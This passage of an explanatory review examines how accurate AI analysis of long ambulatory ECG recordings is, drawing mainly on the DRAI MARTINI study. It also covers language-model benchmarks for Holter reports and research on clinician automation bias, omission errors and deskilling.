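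| Critical arrhythmia | Sensitivity, AI / technicians | Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients, AI / technicians | Positive predictive value, AI / technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF, 30 seconds or longer | 99.1% / 90.5% | 1.1 / 12.0 | 82.3% / 88.9% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia, 30 seconds or longer | 97.3% / 62.9% | 1.6 / 20.6 | 70.6% / 65.8% |
| Pause, 3.5 seconds or longer | 100% / 80.6% | 0.0 / 5.6 | 65.7% / 91.2% |
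| Complete atrioventricular block | 96.4% / 52.6% | 0.3 / 3.8 | 51.2% / 76.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or longer | 98.0% / 64.4% | 0.1 / 2.5 | 27.2% / 67.7% |

Nearly half of the technicians' misses were supraventricular tachycardia, which is rarely fatal, but they also missed more of the dangerous rhythms than the model did. For long pauses, complete block and ventricular tachycardia together, the table shows that the technicians missed about 12 diagnoses per 1,000 patients and the model missed 0.4. Because these rhythms are rare, the figures for ventricular tachycardia are based on roughly 100 patients who had it, and the technicians' true sensitivity for it could plausibly lie anywhere between 55% and 74%.

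The model's alarms were also least reliable for ventricular tachycardia. Per 1,000 patients, it correctly reported long runs in about seven and falsely reported them in about 18, so a physician reviewing these alarms would find that nearly three in four were false. About one in three of the technicians' ventricular tachycardia reports were false. The model was also less reliable than the technicians on pauses, despite its specialised classifier. About a third of the pauses it reported were false, compared with fewer than one in ten of theirs.

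For all critical arrhythmias together, the median rates of 12 and 5 false events per 1,000 patient-days equal about one false event in every six 14-day recordings for the model and one in every 14 for technicians. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the values, was 6 to 74 per 1,000 patient-days for the model and 2 to 153 for technicians, so a clinic's rate with the model may differ widely from one in six.

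The count is also lenient, because a flag counts as correct if the panel saw a different critical arrhythmia on the strip, or second-degree block where the model had reported complete block. It also excludes false flags for milder arrhythmias, which a physician might have to review. The model found every sampled case of second-degree block, while technicians found 39%, but only 42% of the model's reports of second-degree block were right. For runs of ventricular tachycardia shorter than ten seconds, the model's sensitivity was again 100%, compared with 58% for technicians, and 59% of its reports were right.

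How arrhythmias are divided into critical and milder affects these results. Johnson and colleagues classed all second-degree block as milder and did not separate its two types, although one of them can progress to complete block.

### Fourteen times fewer misses, or seventeen?

The paper's abstract reports that the technicians' risk of a missed diagnosis was 14 times the model's, while its conclusion states that AI-only analysis would lead to 17 times fewer missed diagnoses. Both ratios are correct. They differ because the two calculations treat wrong labels differently.

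If a technician finds a long run of ventricular tachycardia but labels it supraventricular, the ventricular tachycardia is a miss under the stricter count. By that count, technicians had 44.3 misses per 1,000 patients and the model had 3.2, a ratio of about 14. The other count excludes such episodes from the misses because they still go to a physician as critical arrhythmias. This lowers the technicians' misses to 39.4 per 1,000 patients and the model's to 2.3, and raises the ratio to about 17. Counting this way assumes that the physician notices and corrects the wrong label.

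The uncertainty ranges, 10 to 19 for the first ratio and 12 to 24 for the second, overlap so much that the choice between the ratios hardly matters. The absolute difference is more useful to a clinic. By either count, the model would have caught about 40 more critical diagnoses per 1,000 patients than the technicians did.

The ratio was also higher in longer recordings. Technicians were about 8 times as likely as the model to miss a diagnosis in recordings of one or two days, 9 times for three to seven days, and 18 times for eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest that time pressure, information overload and the limits of human memory partly explain this, since a model does not tire. That is plausible, but the ranges for the shortest and longest recordings overlap (3 to 20 and 12 to 27), and the study did not measure fatigue. The technicians' older software may also have contributed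 more errors as recordings grew longer.

### The case for calling it safe

Johnson and colleagues conclude that DeepRhythmAI could safely replace the technicians' analysis. They write that they wanted a model that missed as few arrhythmias as possible, and were willing to accept more false alarms, because a cardiologist can reject a false flag but may never learn of a missed arrhythmia.

They also argue that the present system harms patients because monitoring is slow and hard to get. Jeff Healey, one of the study's leaders, told PHRI that patients often wait up to a year for long-term monitoring. If AI makes the analysis cheaper and faster, more people could have a long recording, and some would learn about a dangerous rhythm in time to treat it. DRAI MARTINI did not measure waiting times or costs, so this part of the argument is a prediction.

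The team took its numerical standard of safety from guidelines on blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The guidelines allow physicians to rule out major cardiac events with a single troponin test if it has a negative predictive value of at least 99% and a positive predictive value of at least 70%. DeepRhythmAI reached 99.9% and 71.3%.

The benchmark does not support the conclusion well, because the technicians also met it, with a negative predictive value of 99.1% and a positive predictive value of 82.7%. They still missed one in five critical diagnoses, so meeting the benchmark cannot show that a method is safe. The model's 71.3% also barely meets the benchmark, and it is an average over the five rhythms. The model falls below 70% for pauses, complete block and ventricular tachycardia.

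The technicians could miss so much and still score 99.1% because of how the study calculated the figure. The published rates yield 99.1% only if each patient is counted five times, once for each critical rhythm. So the figure is the chance, averaged over the five rhythms, that a patient with no flag for a rhythm does not have it. A physician reading a report with no critical findings wants to know the chance that the patient has none of the five.

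The paper's rates give an upper limit for that chance. Per 1,000 patients, the model reported about 317 critical findings, true and false. Some patients had more than one, so at least 683 had none. In the worst case, all 3.2 misses would be among those 683 patients, and about one clean report in 210 would have omitted a critical arrhythmia that the technicians found. The same worst-case calculation for the technicians gives one clean report in 18.

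So the model would still pass a 99% standard applied to whole patients, and its advantage over the technicians is clearer on this stricter measure. One in 210 may still be unacceptable. Healey told PHRI that patients and physicians "would not tolerate any failure to diagnose serious arrhythmias", and neither method meets that standard.

### What the comparison leaves open

DRAI MARTINI compared AI alone with technicians who used an older program. Clinics today may also be able to choose a service in which technicians review a modern model's output, as they did in the AMALFI trial. Their review might keep most of the model's gain in sensitivity and remove many of its false alarms before they reach a physician. DRAI MARTINI did not test this arrangement, so it does not show what a service would gain or lose by dismissing technicians who already work with good software. Johnson and colleagues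 acknowledge that the technicians might have performed differently with another algorithm.

The older program's main weakness was probably in labeling rhythms. In the arrhythmias that technicians missed, it and DeepRhythmAI agreed on the positions of 98% of the beats. The older program had detected the beats, but neither it nor the technician had labeled them correctly.

The scoring rules may also have favoured the model over the technicians. A label for a sustained fast rhythm had to match at least 80% of the panel's label in beat type and duration, and a label for a pause had to match 90%. A model that labels every beat by the same method can meet such rules more easily than a technician preparing a report under time pressure. On a strict reading of the rules, a technician who recognised an arrhythmia but marked only part of it could have been counted as missing it. However, the technicians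 had clinical information that the model lacked, which should have helped them.

All the recordings came from one device with two leads. On a single-lead patch, which has no second channel to help identify noise, the model could produce more false alarms and have lower sensitivity. Johnson and colleagues state that their results do not apply to other algorithms and that the model may perform differently on other signals. The figures therefore do not show how well an AI service would perform with a patch and model from other companies.

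Medicalgorithmics, which makes both the recorder and DeepRhythmAI, supplied the study's technology, data curation and statistical analyses. It also paid consulting fees to Linda Johnson, who led the work. Current and former employees wrote the script that selected the strips, and one employee ran analyses with Johnson. However, Johnson and colleagues report that she designed the study before receiving any fees, that the steering group contained no employees, and that the company suggested no changes to the draft. The panels did not know whose labels they were checking, which protects the most important step. But the model's code is proprietary, and outside researchers must apply and pay a fee to examine the data, so independent checking is difficult.

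The largest gap is between the model flagging a finding and a physician diagnosing it. Johnson and colleagues write that direct-to-physician reporting would result in 17 times fewer missed diagnoses, but that holds only if physicians confirm the model's true flags. Per 1,000 patients, the model correctly reported about 226 critical findings. If physicians wrongly rejected one in 70 of these, missed diagnoses would double. Physicians can also reject a technician's correct finding, so this would not necessarily erase the model's advantage. The study did not measure either kind of rejection, because its panels judged strips for research, with no patient to treat and no queue of reports waiting.

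A replication would need to use the same measure, diagnoses missed over a patient's whole recording. Many tests of ECG models use short segments instead. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (Kontou, Miroshnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-HEART, MEDTL's platform for analysing recordings that last several days. Like DeepRhythmAI, it uses one model to screen out noise and others to classify beats and rhythms. But the team tested the rhythm classifier on ten-second segments from internal data. Such a test measures how often the model labels a segment correctly, not how many patients would go home without a diagnosis, which also depends on how often each arrhythmia recurs and how the software turns segments into findings. AI-HEART is also meant for a different workflow, in which clinicians review and edit the results before completing the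 report.

### High sensitivity, modest agreement

The Spanish evaluation of the Cardiologs software on 498 Holters, *The inclusion of a Holter Reading software in the clinical practice*, is closer to a test on whole recordings, though they were much shorter than those in DRAI MARTINI. Its abstract reports a sensitivity of 99.4% and a negative predictive value of 99.5%, but only moderate agreement between the software and cardiologists, with a kappa of 0.43. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

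The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The high sensitivity means that the software almost never labelled a recording normal when the cardiologists had found an abnormality. The kappa of 0.43 measures agreement on the full list of findings, including the type of abnormality. Agreement was excellent for AF, premature ventricular beats and pauses of more than three seconds, but weak or poor for most other findings.

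The abstract doesn't report specificity, but its other figures imply that it was about 60%. They would fit a sample of about 166 recordings that cardiologists judged abnormal and 332 that they judged normal. The software would then have missed one abnormal recording and marked roughly 130 normal ones as abnormal. In that case, one more miss would lower the sensitivity from 99.4% to 98.8%. A clinic could use the software to set aside around 200 normal recordings, as the study proposes, but a person would still need to read the other 300.

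The cardiologists did not fully agree with one another either (kappa 0.67), so some of the software's apparent errors may have been matters of opinion. These figures are worth checking against the journal's June 2026 correction before relying on them.

### Can a language model write the report?

DeepRhythmAI and Cardiologs use networks built to label ECG signals. General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, can write fluent medical prose, so one might be used to read a Holter recording and draft the report. Xie, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on this task in *Holtercare-Bench*, using 788 hospital recordings of 13 to 24 hours. They kept a fifth for the test and used the rest to train and tune two of the models.

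The models could not process raw voltages, so the team converted the signal into columns of numbers or into a video of the moving trace. A full day of recording was too long for some models, so the team had to cut the input short or speed up the video. A model may therefore have missed an arrhythmia because it never received that part of the recording.

Without extra training, the models wrote poor general clinical summaries, scoring between 16 and 36 out of 100 on a scale where 10 to 39 counts as "poor". Training on Holter data raised one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 25 to 41, and another, Phi-4-mini, from 27 to 30. GPT-5-mini, one of the 13 models tested, did the scoring, though cardiologists checked the scoring rules and their consistency. Severe events such as ventricular tachycardia account for only 10 of the 100 points, so the total doesn't reliably show whether a report mentioned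 the dangerous rhythms.

The 13 were mostly small or inexpensive models, several of them from 2025, so their scores do not show what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. They do show how much the form of the question matters. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right diagnosis from a list of options 95% of the time, up from 42%. A Holter recording comes with no such list. When Xie and colleagues asked the two trained models to state, without options, when the heart had beaten fastest or slowest, the models' answers were off by an average of 6.4 and 7.6 hours, compared with about eight hours for random guesses in a 24-hour recording.

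## Do readers stop looking where the software has flagged nothing?

No published study seems to have recorded where people look, how far they scroll or how long they spend on unflagged signal when they read long ECGs with AI. Amani-Beni, Darouei and colleagues (2025) searched seven databases for *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* and found 19 studies with 573 participants. Most of the studies gave students or clinicians a small number of short ECGs, and none tested AI flags on a recording of a day or longer. Fiorina and colleagues timed whole Holter readings, but their data reveal little about whether readers skipped the unflagged hours, because having fewer labels to correct could also let a reader finish 27% sooner.

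The evidence comes from short ECGs, other medical images and laboratory experiments. It suggests that people often search less where software has marked nothing, and sometimes miss more there. How often this happens with long ECGs is unknown.

*Tell Me or Show Me?* (Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering this question. In the study, 23 physicians at a German hospital each diagnosed nine ECGs from a teaching website: three without help, three with the relevant segments marked and three with a written diagnosis. The eye tracker gave usable data for 18 physicians. Without help, they spent 69% of their viewing time outside the segments that mattered for the diagnosis, and with marks this fell to 50%. A written diagnosis hardly changed where they looked. Many participants found the marks distracting and hard to ignore, and some struggled to follow their usual reading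 routine.

The marks were always correct, so nothing important lay outside them and the experiment could not produce an omission error. A short ECG also fits on one page, while a 14-day recording would fill about 55,000 pages at the page rate of the three-lead Holters in *Recognition of Supraventricular Arrhythmias in Holter ECG Recordings by ECHOView Color Map*. Marks on a single page shift a reader's gaze, but flags in a long recording largely determine which pages the reader opens.

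### Why a reader might miss an unflagged run

Suppose a cardiologist opens a 14-day recording in which the software has flagged a run of AF on day 3 and a pause on day 9. The software missed 12 seconds of ventricular tachycardia at 4 a.m. on day 11. The cardiologist can view the full signal, but those 12 seconds are about one part in 100,000 of it. Psychologists have studied several reasons why the cardiologist might not find them.

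One explanation is that attention fades over a long watch. Norman Mackworth studied this decline in vigilance after the British air force became concerned that radar operators were missing signals. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes his experiment, in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps for two hours. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance. Observers missed about 15% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

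A reader who scrolls through all 14 days of a recording has a similar task, and may be less alert by the time they reach day 11. But unlike Mackworth's observers, who had one chance to see each jump, ECG readers can pause and go back. Vigilance decline mainly affects full review, so it is an argument for pre-screening. A cardiologist who opens only the two flagged segments finishes within minutes, though a technician who checks flags for a whole shift may still tire.

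People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, "no tool" was nearly always the right answer, and the volunteers gave it sooner.

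As the software improves, fewer arrhythmias remain in the signal it leaves unflagged, and a person becomes more likely to overlook the ones that remain. At the model's miss rate in DRAI MARTINI, a cardiologist who searched every patient's unflagged signal would encounter a missed critical diagnosis about once in 300 patients.

It is not known what share of the arrhythmias left unflagged by the software a cardiologist would overlook. Wolfe's volunteers were not clinicians and spent only seconds on each picture. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found no rare-target effect with computer marks when people searched for a range of targets, and ECG readers also look for several rhythms at once.

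Complacency is a different problem, in which people stop checking a machine that is usually right. In an experiment published by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. Volunteers caught about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability varied. When they had only the engines to watch, they caught nearly all of the missed faults. In their review of the research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and does not go away with simple practice.

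For a cardiologist with a full clinic, skipping the unflagged signal may be sensible if it contained nothing in the last hundred recordings. If a quick scroll through 14 days takes 20 minutes and the software misses one diagnosis per 300 patients, the cardiologist would spend about 100 hours to find each missed diagnosis, even if they spotted every one. But this assumes the software performs as well on the clinic's recordings as it did in the study, and a cardiologist who never looks at unflagged signal is unlikely to notice if it doesn't.

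The two flags may themselves lead readers to miss other abnormalities. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" when finding one abnormality makes a reader more likely to miss another. In *Satisfaction of search in diagnostic radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) added artificial nodules to chest X-rays and found that readers then detected fewer of the real abnormalities. Later timing experiments by the same group suggested that readers usually keep searching after the first finding but fail to recognise the next one.

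Stopping early could matter more with long ECGs than with X-rays. A second abnormality on a chest X-ray is already in front of the reader, but the reader sees day 11 of a recording only by scrolling to it. In the invented case, the AF and the pause may already explain the patient's symptoms and give the cardiologist a treatment to discuss, leaving little reason to keep looking.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

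The best direct evidence of omission errors in clinicians comes from mammography, where software has marked suspicious areas for decades. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, deliberately chose cases on which the software often failed. Their 60 cases included 30 cancers. The software had marked 10 of these correctly, marked the wrong place on 11, and marked nothing on 9.

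Twenty British readers saw the cases with the software's output. They recalled surprisingly few of the women with cancer, so the team asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the output. The table gives the share of readings in which readers recalled a woman with cancer.

| What the software had done | Readers with software | Readers without software |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
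| Marked only other places (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

Some of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. After experienced readers helped the team identify six of these, the figures for unmarked cancers rose to 33% with software and 54% without, still a large difference.

The software may not account for the whole difference between the two groups, because the team could not assign readers to them at random. Readers without software also did better, by nine points, on the cancers the software had marked correctly. That gap could be due to chance, but a correct mark should not make a cancer harder to find, so the groups may have differed in skill or in how readily they recalled women. Subtracting nine points as a rough correction leaves 16 of the 25 points for unmarked cancers, but only four of the 13 for cancers with marks in the wrong place.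 If that correction is about right, most of the harm came from seeing no marks at all.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Both could happen with an ECG, but the second requires the reader to have seen the abnormality. A cardiologist scrolling through day 11, for example, might see the fast run and dismiss it as noise because it has no flag.

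The readers had all used the software in an earlier trial, in which it missed about 30% of the cancers. In this study it missed two-thirds, and nobody told them. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting. If an ECG service's software starts to miss more arrhythmias after an update or a change to a different patch, readers may first notice that they have fewer flags to check.

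A third of the cases without any marks in the test contained cancer, so trusting the absence of marks was a much worse strategy than it would be in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The mammography readers also had only four images per woman, and the team had asked them to examine these in the usual way before looking at the marks. A long ECG gives readers far more signal and much less opportunity to examine it all. But the software has several chances to flag a recurring arrhythmia, whereas a mammogram is a single examination.

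Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, avoided the problem of comparing different readers by re-analysing the earlier trial, in which the same 50 readers had judged 180 mammograms both with and without the software. The original analysis had found no significant average effect, but the re-analysis suggested that the software helped some readers and hindered others. It raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from normal cases. It lowered sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points for the six best readers.

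That would mean about 13 fewer correct recalls in the 90 readings by the six best readers. The software had failed to mark most of the difficult cancers correctly, so it may have led good readers to dismiss correct suspicions. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 3 to 26 points, and the team chose the groups after seeing the data. Readers who score best on one occasion also tend to score lower the next time, though Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this had little effect on the result. If ECG readers respond similarly, having the most experienced cardiologist do the final review would protect patients less than a clinic might expect.

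### Searching less without missing more

Eye-tracking experiments show that software marks can reduce how much of an image people search. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, asked 47 volunteers to find targets in noisy images. For some volunteers, a simulated detection system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. Volunteers with marks looked at less of the images. In the experiment where the marks showed where a target might be, they performed better overall but missed more of the unmarked targets than volunteers without marks.

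Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, then made targets rare in an artificial task modelled on mammography. Simple marks now impaired detection of unmarked targets even more. Pre-screening combines marks and rare targets in the same way, because flags take the reader to likely arrhythmias and those left elsewhere are very rare. An interactive version of the software did not impair detection. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, also reduced misses by showing marks only after people had searched the image themselves. That would be hard to do with 14 days of signal.

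Other experiments have found a similar pattern, which *The message matters* calls an over-reliance effect. People miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly, but when it doesn't, they miss more than they would without software. These experiments were mostly laboratory searches of still images, so they are better evidence that the effect exists in ECG reading than of how large it is.

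People can search less of an image without missing more. In a second experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, the marks gave information about what an object was, and people again looked at less of the image but missed no more unmarked targets. In a recent study, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI (Iversen, 2025, *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time*). *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that the radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast.

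AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the researchers describe this as a more efficient search but acknowledge that directing the eyes this way may raise concerns about automation bias. Both views are compatible with the result. If AI marks most cancers, average accuracy can rise because the gain on those outweighs a loss on the few it leaves unmarked. To measure that loss, a study must separately count the cancers that the AI failed to mark.

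Skipping uninformative parts of an image is also a normal part of expertise. In one pilot study that Amani-Beni and colleagues summarise, cardiologists looked at about 68 points on each ECG and residents at about 144, yet the cardiologists made more correct diagnoses. The study had only eight participants, but larger studies in the same review found a similar pattern. However, those cardiologists chose where to look, whereas when software flags parts of a recording for review, it largely determines where readers look.

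Marks don't always shorten a reading, either. In CT colonography, readers search a long series of views of the bowel for polyps, which makes the task closer to reading a Holter than mammography is. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an eye-tracking study in which marks drew readers to polyps sooner but also led them to spend more time on the scans. Total reading time is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly someone has searched the unmarked parts.

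### When the reader never sees the rest

All of these experiments gave people the complete image. In flagged-only review and direct-to-physician reporting, a cardiologist would miss the patient's unflagged run on day 11 however carefully they read, because they would never receive that part of the signal.

A little arithmetic shows what this costs. Let *s* be the share of patients with an arrhythmia in whom the software flags it, and *u* the chance that a reader finds one that it missed. If readers confirm every correct flag, the share of arrhythmias that reach the report is

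*s* + (1 − *s*) × *u*.

When readers never see the unflagged signal, *u* is zero and detection can't exceed the software's sensitivity. With software that finds 90% of arrhythmias, a reader who catches half the rest would raise detection to 95%. With the 98.6% that Johnson and colleagues report, the same reader would raise it to only 99.3%. The 98.6% is probably somewhat too high, since it leaves out shared misses. Still, hiding the unflagged signal clearly leads to fewer additional misses when the software is very good, and to none if readers would never have looked there anyway.

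Capsule endoscopy is a real example of this way of working. The patient swallows a small camera that takes tens of thousands of pictures on its way through the gut, and a physician normally watches them as a video. *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding* (Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues, 2024) compared this standard reading with one in which physicians saw only images selected by AI. In 133 patients at 14 European centres, the AI-assisted readings found a possible or likely source of bleeding in 98 patients and the standard readings in 82. Mean reading time for the small bowel fell from 33.7 minutes to 3.8 with AI.

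So people who saw only selected images found more than people who had the whole video. The additional lesions were also visible in the video, and those watching it evidently overlooked or dismissed some of them. This supports the argument that selection can protect patients from the limits of human attention. But a net gain of 16 patients does not show how many had a lesion that only the standard reading found, and selection would have harmed those patients.

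An earlier and much larger study, *Gastroenterologist-Level Identification of Small-Bowel Diseases and Normal Variants by Capsule Endoscopy Using a Deep-Learning Model* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2019), compared reading with AI to conventional reading in 5,000 patients and had a similar result. Sensitivity was 99.9% with AI and 74.6% with conventional reading, and mean reading time fell from 96.6 minutes to 5.9. As in the Paris Holter study, experts re-examined only the disagreements, so a lesion that both readings missed counted as absent.

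In capsule endoscopy, as in long ECG recording, a few seconds can matter in hours of mostly normal material. But more than half of the patients in the study by Spada and colleagues had a relevant lesion, and dangerous rhythms are uncommon in many groups who wear a patch. Physicians can sometimes find the same lesion by repeating the examination, while a 12-second arrhythmia may not recur during the next recording. Judging a rhythm also often requires seeing the beats before and after it, rather than the single clear picture that may be enough to recognise a lesion.

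Some services fall between these two cases. A physician may have access to the raw recording but have to request it from a company and wait, and in a busy clinic will probably do so only when a report doesn't fit the patient's symptoms. Among the filters for insertable monitors, SmartECG leaves its rejected episodes on display, so warning readers about complacency could help. AccuRhythm hides episodes from readers, and only better software or a check by someone else would help with those.

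### Losing the skill to check

Even when the full signal is available, readers can search it only if they know how. Those who work from flags for years may get worse at finding arrhythmias without them, and new technicians may never learn to do it. The best-known evidence for this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps. Some hospitals use AI that marks polyps on the live video.

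Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that continuous exposure to AI had made them less attentive when they worked without it.

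Critics doubt that loss of skill explains the result. The patients before and after were different people, and the centres may have changed in other ways. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those done with AI are included. Endoscopists who were busier, and perhaps more tired, might find fewer polyps. It would also be surprising if such experienced people lost a skill within three months.

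Another figure from the study supports the critics. After AI was introduced, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations they did with it, which is also below the 28.4% they had found before. Loss of skill could contribute to that, but so could a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas. The drop of six percentage points in examinations without AI is a reason to investigate further, but the study cannot show how much of it AI caused.

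Similar before-and-after data for ECG readers seem to be lacking, and the comparison with colonoscopy has limits. An endoscopist has to expose the bowel wall while searching it, whereas an ECG reader works on a finished recording and can go back. Technicians have also relied on software for decades, so any skill they had in reading unmarked signal may have declined before machine-learning models arrived.

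If clinicians reviewed only what the software flagged, nobody would use that skill in daily work, so its loss could go unnoticed for a long time. Clinics would need it when the software failed, or when a patient kept fainting despite a clean report and a cardiologist decided to search the recording. Researchers need it too, because testing future software will require people who can label every beat by hand, as the panels in DRAI MARTINI did to judge the model.

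## Do readers accept wrong labels and dismiss right ones?

The software names the arrhythmia before a reader opens the flagged stretch of the recording, and the reader has to decide whether the name is right. Accepting a wrong label is a commission error and can lead to treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have. If the reader rejects a correct label, the effect is the same as if the software had never flagged the arrhythmia.

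The Paris Holter study provides limited evidence that readers accept wrong labels in day-long recordings, because cardiologists using the AI platform left some of its false AF labels uncorrected. The ECG experiments below used short, standard 12-lead ECGs, which show far more views of each beat than a patch does. The newest experiments with wrong AI advice did not use ECGs.

### Thirty fellows in Brno

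Two papers analyse the same 9,000 readings from a hospital in Brno, Czech Republic. Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, recruited 15 junior physicians training in cardiology and 15 training in other specialties, such as oncology and gastroenterology. Each of these fellows read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round, the ECGs had no suggested diagnosis. In another, each had one suggestion, which was deliberately wrong for half the ECGs. In the last round, each had four suggestions, one of them right.

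When the single suggestion was right, the cardiology fellows agreed with it 89.6% of the time and the other readers 87.5%. When it was wrong, the cardiology fellows accepted it 30.7% of the time and the other readers 42.3%, but this difference could be due to chance.

In Novotny and colleagues' study, right suggestions raised accuracy much more than wrong ones lowered it. The odds of a correct reading, meaning the chance of a correct reading divided by the chance of an incorrect one, were 1.4 times as high with no suggestion as with a wrong one. With a right suggestion, they were 10.9 times as high as with a wrong one. A fellow who reads half the ECGs correctly unaided would therefore read about 42% correctly with wrong suggestions and 89% with right ones.

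*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger effect from the same readings. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy dropped by 43% among cardiology fellows and 59% among the others. The abstract doesn't give the baseline, but it was probably accuracy with right suggestions. If accuracy had fallen 43% from the unaided level, the odds of a correct reading would have been at least 1.75 times as high without a suggestion as with a wrong one, but Novotny and colleagues found a ratio of 1.4. These drops therefore probably overstate the harm of a wrong label compared with no label.

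The fellows also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. When cardiology fellows read an ECG correctly, their average rating was 8.4 with a right suggestion, 8.0 with none and 7.8 with a wrong one, so wrong suggestions slightly lowered their confidence in correct answers. Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. Without suggestions, the correlation was 0.21 in both groups, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With wrong suggestions, it fell to 0.12 for cardiology fellows and 0.15 for the others. A clinic that asks physicians to seek a second opinion whenever they feel unsure would therefore miss many of their mistakes.

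Real software is usually right more than half the time, and readers who rarely find it wrong may accept more of its errors than the fellows did. But the fellows had no information about the patients, and such information might have helped them recognize some of the wrong suggestions.

Novotny and colleagues recommend that ECG machines show several possible diagnoses, because the fellows did better with four suggestions than with none. The evidence doesn't fully support this advice. The four suggestions always included the right answer, but software that has misread a rhythm may well leave it out. The fellows also always got the four suggestions in the last round, when they had already seen every ECG twice.

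### Readers and software fail on the same ECGs

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti found a similar result in a 2003 American experiment with 30 medical residents and 23 ECGs. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results. When the computer's diagnosis was right, residents read 68% of ECGs correctly with it and 53% without it. When it was wrong, they read 48% correctly with it and 57% without it.

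The residents gained 15 points from right labels and lost 9 from wrong ones, so they would benefit on average if more than about 38% of labels were right. Most software exceeds that threshold overall. *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm* (Shah and Rubin, 2007) found that 59% of one program's labels of abnormal rhythm were right. But labels for a particular rhythm can fall below the threshold and do harm, even when the average is good. In DRAI MARTINI, only 27% of the model's labels of long ventricular tachycardia were right. The 38% is only a rough guide, because the residents' figures come from different software and shorter ECGs.

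A wrong label is most harmful when the reader could not have identified the rhythm alone. *Computer-based rhythm diagnosis and its possible influence on nonexpert electrocardiogram readers* (Hakacova, 2012) compared two programs with three non-expert clinicians on 500 ECGs. When a clinician had the rhythm wrong, one program was right only 28% of the time and the other 25%. If a reader misread 10% of rhythms and followed the software on exactly those ECGs, the error rate would fall only to about 7.5%. The clinicians did not see the programs' labels, so the study measured how often clinicians and programs were wrong on the same ECGs, but not whether the labels influenced the clinicians.

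In 1995, Hillson, Connelly and Liu used simulated cases to test how computer ECG diagnoses influence physicians. According to Lindow and colleagues, two of the ECGs carried a wrong computer diagnosis of the rhythm, and only 24% of the primary care physicians corrected one and 10% the other.

Wrong labels can also change treatment without changing how readers interpret the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents a short case description and an ECG. Some of the residents also saw a wrong computer interpretation. It had no measurable effect on how they read the ECG, yet 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Even among residents who read the ECG as showing poor blood flow, 54% of those who saw the wrong interpretation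 recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who did not. The study used a single ECG, so the size of the effect may differ in other cases. If something similar happens with long recordings, studies that check only the physician's final rhythm diagnosis will underestimate the harm from wrong labels.

### Atrial fibrillation that wasn't there

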